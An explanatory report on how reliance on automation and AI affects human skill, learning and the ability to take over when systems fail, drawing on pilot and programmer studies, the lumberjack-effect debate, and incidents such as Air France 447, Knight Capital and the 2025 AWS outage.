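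The first tests covered the hand-eye skills of reading the instruments and working the controls. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed how to steer, and then by hand without that display. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without either aid. Even so, the 16 pilots kept to 47 of 48 assigned courses when they flew the arrival that way. They controlled their speed less well, especially in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing. Casner and colleagues judged these skills rusty but largely intact.

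The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacon, which they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. The worst mistakes happened when pilots failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

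Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced three faults without warning. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading into trouble | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
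| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

"Trouble" means that a pilot left the assigned altitude or heading or, when the airspeed reading was false, slowed until the stall warning went off. Almost every pilot noticed something odd, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five who did not compare their altimeter with the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the airspeed problem, and one set it off 13 times.

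Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Some of the tasks may always have been harder than holding a course, and a false airspeed reading would trouble any crew. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues summarise, partly makes up for the missing baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position, calculate in their heads and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Both studies found the same split between hand-eye and mental skills, and they have different weaknesses, which makes the finding more credible.

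The division matters because supervising an AI is almost entirely the second kind of work. The operator of a social media feed has to know which weights are active, remember what the last change did, and question a dashboard figure that doesn't fit the others. Nobody has shown that engineers forget these things at the same rate as pilots forget navigation, but the pilots' results give little reason to expect that engineers will keep this knowledge without practice.

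Whether experienced staff lose skills may depend on what they do while the automation is running. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 16 pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most made more navigation errors, and differences in wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. But pilots who navigate well may also find it easier to follow along, and 16 people are too few to show which causes the other.

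### Staff who say they are losing skills

Elsewhere, most of the evidence is self-reported. In a survey of US health-care workers reported in Scientific American's *Early results are in—and they’re not good* (2026), 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The article's subheading states that AI tools degrade physicians' abilities, a stronger claim than the colonoscopy studies can support. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a similar survey of software practitioners, in which 64.2 per cent named skill degradation as a problem and 73.7 per cent named over-dependence. According to the study, such answers do not establish any measurable change in ability.

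Staff who are asked whether they have lost skills could overstate or understate the loss. Someone who has read a lot about deskilling may take every forgotten command as a sign of it. But *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that professionals may not know how far their skills have declined, and often play the decline down when asked. Writers in that study were therefore asked what they did to maintain their skills, instead of how much they had lost.

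Some researchers have studied what happens when the AI is taken away. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models to work without them for four days and keep a diary. The participants found gaps in their ability to carry out tasks, but doing the work themselves also led them to reclaim professional values. Nobody scored their work, so an unfamiliar routine could account for some of the difficulty. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of cancer radiotherapy staff, describes a workshop in which "a couple of" planners had to draw up a treatment plan from scratch. The researchers saw the result as a vivid example of deskilling, but it is weak evidence because they called the exercise informal and had no earlier scores for comparison. One physicist in the study reported a different kind of loss: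 "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." A person in that position might still have the skill but fail to use it.

In programming, the loss of unaided skill would also distort measurements of what AI contributes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that timed experienced developers on tasks with and without AI. The researchers noted that developers who get used to AI might become slower without it, so that AI would appear to speed them up even if their assisted work had not improved, but they did not measure whether this had happened. Suppose a task takes a developer 10 hours unaided and 8 with AI. If a year of disuse raises the unaided time to 12 hours, the apparent saving grows from 2 hours to 4, though the developer is no faster with AI than before. Budzyń and colleagues raised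 the same concern about colonoscopy trials.

### How quickly skills fade and return

The clearest figure for how fast skills fade is Mengelkoch's four months, but it comes from pilots who had stopped flying altogether. Staff who supervise an AI usually keep some contact with the work, which might slow the loss. The Polish doctors appeared to decline in about three months even though they were still examining patients unaided on many days. Such a fast loss of skill would be surprising, which adds to the suspicion that their effort or working conditions had changed. Neither study tracked performance from month to month, so we can't tell whether such skills fade steadily or drop early and then level off.

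There is even less evidence on recovery. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well at the end of the trial as at the start, but they had shown no clear dip in between, so the trial can't show how long recovery takes. The accountants at AccComp took many months to relearn their task. One result from the simulator suggests that refresher training doesn't always help. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those failures but not to investigate new ones.

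*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that could answer more of this question. A company would measure its teams' expertise, then give them an AI checking tool in random order, so that at any time some teams had used it longer than others. The researchers would periodically remove the tool and count how many planted errors each team caught. Comparing teams in the same month would avoid the problem that spoiled the Polish comparison, because a busy winter would affect all the teams at once. To measure recovery, the researchers would also have to keep testing teams after they returned to unaided work and record how long each took to regain its original score.

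## Do newcomers still acquire the understanding?

The doctors and pilots had a skill they could lose and perhaps recover, but an engineer who has used AI since the first day of the job may never have developed one. People who have forgotten how to do a task usually remember that it had awkward parts, and can look them up or practise them, but an engineer who never learned it may not know which questions to ask and has no experience to help them notice when an AI's answer is plausible but wrong.

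For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. They mostly decided whether to use AI by asking themselves if they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. The rule is sensible, but beginners know how to do little and would normally learn the rest by doing it. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which employers increasingly want newcomers who can judge an AI's work, but learning through AI makes that judgement harder to build.

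As Bainbridge feared for plant operators, a company may not notice that newcomers lack this understanding until its older staff have gone. Suppose eight of a team's ten engineers learned the system by hand, and the other two have only worked through AI. Each year two of the eight leave, and the company replaces them with people who have also only worked through AI. After four years nobody on the team has run the system unaided, even if its output has risen every year.

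### The Trio experiment

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new tool when an AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts one job and works on others while it waits. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

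Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to work with an AI chat assistant and 26 to work without one, and let everyone search the web. Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had access to their code, and could write a full solution to either task. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but were told to work as fast as they could.

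The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants could not use AI for it. They had to find errors, work out what pieces of code did and explain the ideas behind the library. They did not have to write code, because small syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738), so a typical AI user would have scored below roughly three quarters of the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in 100 such experiments (p = 0.010). AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.391). However, all of them completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

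The "17%" gap in scores that Shen and Tamkin describe is in percentage points, since Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. Even 17 percentage points looks slightly too high, because a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 per cent. The safest reading is a gap of 15 to 17 percentage points.

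The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, but they offer a likely explanation for the pattern. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the median AI user ran into one. Participants could learn how Trio works from some of these errors. For example, calling an asynchronous function in Python doesn't run it, because the programmer must also tell the program to wait for it. Someone who forgets gets a warning and has to find out why. Most AI users' code worked the first time they ran it, so they had less chance to learn this. Engineers learned about their systems in much the same way from the routine faults Kalache describes.

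### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The patterns cover 24 people.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
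| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly level with the programmers who had no AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33 per cent. So half of the AI users accounted for almost all of the difference between the AI group and the group without AI.

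An explanation gives the learner a rule to apply to the next problem, such as why the program has to wait for a function, while working code shows only that the current problem is gone. The participants with the lowest scores took longer than anyone else, but they had the assistant diagnose their errors, and the others probably learned most from doing that themselves. Time spent on the code didn't help by itself, since participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it in.

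The groups are tiny, and an average of 86 per cent from two people is weak evidence. Participants also chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better at learning, and might have scored well whatever they did. Anthropic's summary accordingly claims no causal link between the patterns and the scores.

### Would a newer tool change the result?

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who delegate a task learn less from it, but objects to other conclusions readers might draw. AI users were 25 per cent faster when those who retyped the AI's code were excluded, so the experiment is poor evidence that AI saves no time. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the results came out. And a person who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by finishing more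 tasks.

Someone who learns 75 per cent as much from each task, as in Goedecke's example, has to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. It is plausible that extra tasks make up the difference for knowledge that accumulates, such as a rough idea of what each part of a system does. This is less plausible for debugging, because engineers who delegate repairs don't practise them, however many they delegate.

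A better model might have saved the AI users some trouble, but it isn't clear that it would have taught them more. Shen and Tamkin expected agents, which edit the code themselves, to reduce learning further. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) tested something close to this with 54 computer science students, who built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half had an agent that changed their files directly. The rest had a chatbot limited to general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, which was dated by 2026.

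The agent's users produced more complete pages in less time than the chatbot's users. Afterwards, without looking at their code, they answered about 67 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the chatbot's users. In one kind of question, students saw two equivalent pieces of code and had to pick the one from their own program. The agent's users got 59 per cent of these right, little better than chance, while the chatbot's users got 96 per cent.

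The groups scored about the same, at 74 and 75 per cent, on another kind of question, which asked what the page would do if a line of code changed. A mental model should help people make this sort of prediction. The agent's users may have understood how their page behaved without knowing how the code produced that behaviour. Balepur and colleagues also suspect that these questions were too easy.

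All the students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent's users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. Better code can therefore make up for some missing understanding, at least on a small program that the student finished an hour earlier.

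### Answers and hints

People in the Trio experiment chose whether to ask the assistant for answers or explanations. Bastani and colleagues (2025) instead assigned the kind of help in a high-school mathematics trial, which Fan (2026) summarises in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. About 1,000 students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or no AI, and then sat an exam without AI.

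With the ordinary chatbot, students did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. The 17 per cent is relative to the scores of students without AI, unlike the figure for Trio. With the hints, students did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. Such guardrails seem to prevent at least some of the harm, and any developer can add them without building a new model. The trial also shows that assisted work can badly mislead a teacher, since the students who were learning least looked better than those without AI until the exam.

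Other experiments have had mixed results. In one that Fan describes, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was mainly among participants who had asked for explanations. In another, 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally. The harm can evidently last longer than the hour that Shen and Tamkin observed.

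Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reviews two studies. In a three-month experiment, some patent lawyers used AI and others did not, and then all of them did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor, as if AI had taught some of them and done the work for others. In the other study, when a call centre's AI assistant broke down, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they started using it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

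### Code that nobody on the team can explain

Programmers have spoken of "technical debt" since 1992, when Ward Cunningham used the metaphor for immature code that saves time now but requires more work later. "Cognitive debt" is a newer term, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) sets out its several meanings. For a team, it is the gap between how well its members understand their software and how well they need to understand it to do their work, most plainly when the code works but no one on the team can explain it.

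Suppose an agent adds a rule to the social media feed that hides any post with three reports in an hour. The tests pass and an engineer approves the change. Six months later, rival groups begin reporting each other's posts, and the posts disappear. The ranking weights don't explain it, and nobody remembers the rule. These engineers may still be very skilled, since cognitive debt is a lack of knowledge about one system. But a team that never learned to trace a fault would find it much harder to regain that knowledge.

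Teams sometimes take on this debt knowingly. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) explains, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." Some developers in that study gave later bugs back to the AI and relied on tests to confirm the fix. This keeps the software running, but the team still doesn't understand it and now needs the AI to maintain it.

Oertel and colleagues tried to measure the gap for individuals. Their 35 participants (students, academic staff and developers) wrote one short program themselves and produced another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participants had never seen.

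| Whose code | Planted errors found | Average seconds per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 |
| Produced by the participant with AI | 80% | 60 |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 109 |

People who had prompted an AI for code understood it better than a stranger's code but not as well as code they had written themselves. About half of them rated their understanding of the AI's code and their own the same. One participant said they had checked the AI's code only by running the tests: "That's a problem for my future self." Each program was a single function, and several participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

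*More Code, Less Understanding?*, a 2026 journal article by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, uses "code ownership" to mean a person's ability to answer questions about code they have just produced. In software teams, the term more often means long-term familiarity with code or responsibility for it. In the study, 69 students, researchers and professional developers each did one task with AI and one without, with up to 75 minutes per task. The median participant completed 84 per cent of the task with AI and 35 per cent without. The median score on questions about the code was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without.

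Many managers would accept that loss, since it is small and the gain is large. The comparison may even overstate the loss, because AI users were usually answering questions about a more complete program. But participants could look at their code while they answered, which makes it more surprising that some couldn't explain it.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found no significant loss of comprehension when programmers used GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, to modify existing code. They scored 48 per cent with it and 52 per cent without. Nobody in either group had written the original code, so Copilot had less of an author's knowledge to displace. Programmers completed more of the task with Copilot but did not understand the code better.

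### Mentors who can't tell what newcomers know

Gaps in a newcomer's understanding matter less if a senior colleague spots them early. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects this in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors from open-source projects. They read three years of discussions on the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

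Mentors had always judged newcomers by their work, but that work is now weaker evidence of understanding. One mentor chose an applicant with a sound proposal and later found that the applicant "does not know how to use Git", the standard tool for tracking changes to code. When another mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, they replied with an answer written by AI. Balepur's experiment suggests why work is now weaker evidence. Among students with the agent, novices handed in pages as good as those of more knowledgeable students but understood them less well.

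Mentors now spend more time checking whether newcomers understand their own work and less time teaching them. This threatens the programme's future, because some of each year's newcomers return as mentors. One organisation has already withdrawn because the work was too much for it. Mentors also reported benefits, such as help with first reviews and with settling newcomers in. Xing and colleagues found that mentors can no longer tell what newcomers learn, but did not interview any newcomers, so the study does not establish how much newcomers learn.

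### What developers say they have gained

Many developers say that AI has taught them things. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers. In 45 per cent of the answers, developers described doing familiar work faster. In 36.9 per cent, they described work that had been out of reach, such as a server programmer building the part of a product that users see. In 12.4 per cent, they described new kinds of work, such as directing agents and setting the standards for what they produce.

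More than a third of the answers mentioned understanding or learning something faster. One developer could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes, where it used to take days. Others had AI set them a series of exercises, or asked it questions they would have hesitated to put to a manager. These people used AI to understand a system before changing it, much like the programmers who did well on the Trio quiz. A newcomer without a patient senior colleague could gain a lot from this.

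The survey can't show how much anyone learned. Choudhuri and colleagues asked people to name gains but not losses, and didn't test their knowledge. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had five years' experience or less, so most already had skills they could use to judge what the AI told them. Choudhuri and colleagues also distinguish between reach and understanding. A developer who builds a deployment pipeline with AI has extended their reach, but may need the same help next time. They warn that such people could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge.

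### Usage records and learning studies

Fan argues that the encouraging and the worrying results often concern different things. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, largely with skilled people using what they already know. The records contain the task and the output, but not what the person could do afterwards without AI. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, for example, can't show whether the sessions made anyone more expert. Experiments do measure what people can do afterwards without AI, but with about 1,000 people at most and usually over a short period.

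A few platforms record both practice and results. After ChatGPT appeared, students on one learning platform that Fan cites spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores then rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, the ratings of users with stronger signs of AI use rose slightly less, with a shortfall of about 6 per cent of the average gain. The link was smaller, and could have been due to chance, among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds for those contests admit people who use AI to practise and exclude those who use it to avoid practising.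 But good programmers can also solve problems at the first attempt without AI, so ability might explain part of the difference between the two groups.

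## What happens when people must take over?

While the automation runs smoothly, an engineer who never learned how the system works may do the job as well as one who did. That knowledge matters at a takeover, when a person has to act in the automation's place. Taking over means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, choosing a response, carrying it out, and checking the result. A mental model of the system matters at every step, and a mistake at one step usually spoils the next.

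In the earlier example of the feed with posts A and B, suppose the AI has cut the report penalty from 20 to 4, so that B has narrowly overtaken A. The operator needs to know how many reports come in on a normal morning to notice this, and which changes could have produced the same totals to diagnose it. This operator wrongly guesses that the AI tripled the comment weight, and cuts that weight to a third without checking its current value. A returns to the top, so the repair seems to have worked.

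But the report penalty is still only 4. A third post, C, has a 0.16 chance of a like, no chance of a comment, and ten times A's chance of a report. Under the original weights it would have scored −0.04, below A's 0.13. After the mistaken repair it scores 0.12 and A scores 0.11, so the operator has promoted a post that many people report. With a better mental model, the operator would have had a prediction to check. If the comment weight had been the cause, restoring it should have brought reports back to normal across the whole feed, as well as reversing the order of two posts.

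In the 2000 lecture *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley explains that a pilot's mental model directs their attention to some information and away from the rest, gives that information meaning, and lets them predict what will happen next. A wrong model can therefore draw a person's attention away from the evidence that would correct it.

One of Endsley's examples is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew entered "R" into the flight management computer, expecting it to stand for a radio beacon called Rozo, but in the computer's database it stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. The display showed their route clearly, so they turned back towards the right course. But it did not show the ground beneath the route, and they kept descending with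 no sign that they knew how close the mountains were.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers call people who watch a machine work without controlling it "out of the loop". According to Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), such people miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and forget how to do the work by hand. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley mention a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

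In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had kept some control. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had gone from actively working out what to do to passively receiving the answer.

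Not every way of keeping people involved helps, though. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, 30 students eliminated coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing the work, from fully manual to fully automatic. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed control back at three random times, for a minute each time. While the automation was working, students did best when they made the plans and the computer carried them out. Computer help with forming plans made them slower, perhaps because they had to consider its suggestions as well as their own. Endsley later reported that students recovered most slowly from a failure when they had been able to queue tasks in advance. Someone who queues tasks makes every decision but then has little reason to keep watching the screen.

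*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with an arrangement in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept that decision. This shows that they were more alert while the automation worked, but it doesn't show how well they would have taken over from it.

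The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments published in 2014. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend its conclusion, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The more a system automates, the better people perform with it on ordinary days, and the worse they perform when it fails. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

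Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks instead. It ranked each experiment's versions from least to most automated, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the results followed the same order. Tau is 1 when two orders match perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
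|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. A tau of −0.34 could correspond to a delay of one second or one minute. The results after failure also varied. Five of the nine experiments found that more automation made performance worse, three found no relation, and one found the opposite. Endsley and Kiris's experiment found one of the most consistent declines, with a tau of −0.84.

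The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau was +0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a failure. If this pattern holds, designers could let an AI gather and interpret data but leave the choice of action to a person. However, the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the others did not test people after a failure.

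### Do expert crews show the same effect?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to experts doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone but students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

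Jamieson and Skraaning then reported an experiment of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They put eight licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews followed a computerised procedure for testing pressure-relief valves at four levels of automation, from manual to highly automated. One valve stuck open, and the automation could not continue past it. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the valve, and it did not reduce their workload. It increased their situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The level of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores.

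Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They argued that the valve had failed but the computerised procedure had not, and that a more automated assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews had reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues also objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the fault.

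The objection about awareness is strong, because an operator taking over needs to know the system's present state above all. The objection about the valve is weaker, because a crew must take over when its automated procedure stops halfway, whether the software or the plant caused the stop. This experiment leaves out procedures that give wrong instructions, which are arguably more dangerous because they may not stop at all.

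In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticism about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they kept their sceptical conclusion.

The two sides have mostly studied different people. The lumberjack effect has reasonable support among people who learned a laboratory task in a few hours. Licensed nuclear crews know their plant thoroughly and rehearse emergencies, so they may have kept a mental model that the laboratory participants never had time to form. If that explains the difference, a company whose engineers are losing that knowledge, or never acquired it, should take little reassurance from the nuclear results.

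### Air France 447

Investigators have reconstructed some real takeovers almost second by second. The automation in the next three cases followed rules that people had written and used no AI.

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 and the aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

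The two copilots noticed the problem at once, and one said they had lost the speeds. Usable readings returned within about a minute. If the crew had held the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would have flown on safely. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning the air flowing over the wings could no longer hold it up. At one point he said he had the impression they were going extremely fast. When the captain came back from his rest break, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot told him that they had lost control and did not understand what was happening. The crew needed to push the nose down to recover, but none of them ever identified the stall.

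A poor mental model explains much of this. The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and the altitude readings correctly showed the aircraft falling fast. Casner's pilots had similar trouble with false airspeed readings in the simulator. The Air France copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

But the aircraft also gave them misleading evidence. Its computers rejected speed readings below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the stall warning when the readings fell that low. Later, when the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, as though lowering the nose had caused the stall. No instrument displayed the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have revealed the stall directly. The guidance bars on the pilots' displays also reappeared from time to time and sometimes directed them to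 raise the nose. A crew with a good mental model could have recognized the stall despite this evidence, but the design made that much harder to do in four minutes.

### Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, misdiagnosed their problem and acted on the misdiagnosis. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, described what happened in a 2013 order.

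In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying this signal activated Power Peg on that server. Power Peg broke each order into smaller ones and kept sending them because it did not detect that the original order was complete.

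Knight's staff could see that the firm was trading wildly and suspected the code they had just installed, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left all eight servers with only the old code, and incoming orders began to activate Power Peg on those seven too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million.

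Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a sudden fault, and it would have worked if the new code had been to blame. To see why it would fail here, someone had to know both the system's present state, in which one server differed from the rest, and its logic, because the same signal had a different meaning in the old code. Nine years after the firm stopped using Power Peg, hardly anyone had a reason to remember that older meaning.

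Better tools could have protected Knight from its staff's wrong diagnosis. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. A screen showed the firm's growing holdings, but someone had to watch it, and it did not compare the holdings with a limit on total exposure. The staff also had no written procedure for such an incident. A limit that stopped trading automatically would have contained the loss even if nobody understood its cause. The staff's poor mental model made the loss worse, but the lack of such a limit allowed a mistake on one server to threaten the whole company.

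### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to much of the internet, began in its Northern Virginia data centres at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers found the first fault fairly quickly but had far more trouble with its consequences. Amazon published a detailed account of the outage.

Many AWS services store information in a database called DynamoDB. Other programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. One automated program drew up plans for DynamoDB's DNS entries, and three identical copies of a second program applied them. Before applying a plan, each copy checked that the plan was newer than the one in use. That night, one copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it applied its plan, its check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer plan with a much older one. Another copy, which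 was clearing away old plans, then deleted this one. That left DynamoDB with no address, and the automation could not repair the empty entry.

Engineers identified the address book as the source of the trouble at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes into the outage, and had restored its entries by 2:25 a.m. This made DynamoDB reachable again, but the rest of AWS did not recover. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a kind of lease on each one, and these leases had been running out during the outage. It now had so many to renew at once that the attempts expired before it could finish them and went back in the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system at 4:14 a.m. The leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but customers could not start new virtual machines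 normally until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the outage began. Amazon gave no figure for its customers' losses.

Amazon's account doesn't record what individual engineers believed that night, so it can't show that they had a poor mental model of the address system. The original fault was a design flaw triggered by a rare accident of timing, and even an engineer who knew the system well might not have foreseen it. The engineers were also slowed down because some of the internal tools they needed for the repair relied on DynamoDB. A gap in understanding better explains the second half of the outage. The engineers knew how to restore each part, but the organisation had not worked out how the parts would behave when they were all recovering at once. Amazon afterwards switched off the address automation worldwide until it could add protections.

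### Taking over from an AI agent

The software in these cases would have done the same thing again under the same conditions. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that findings about such automation may not carry over to generative AI. Earlier systems usually automated part of a task, in one field, for people trained to use them. A general-purpose model can gather and analyse information, choose an answer and set out how to act on it, in almost any field and for people with no training. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the lumberjack effect will stay the same, grow stronger or change form.

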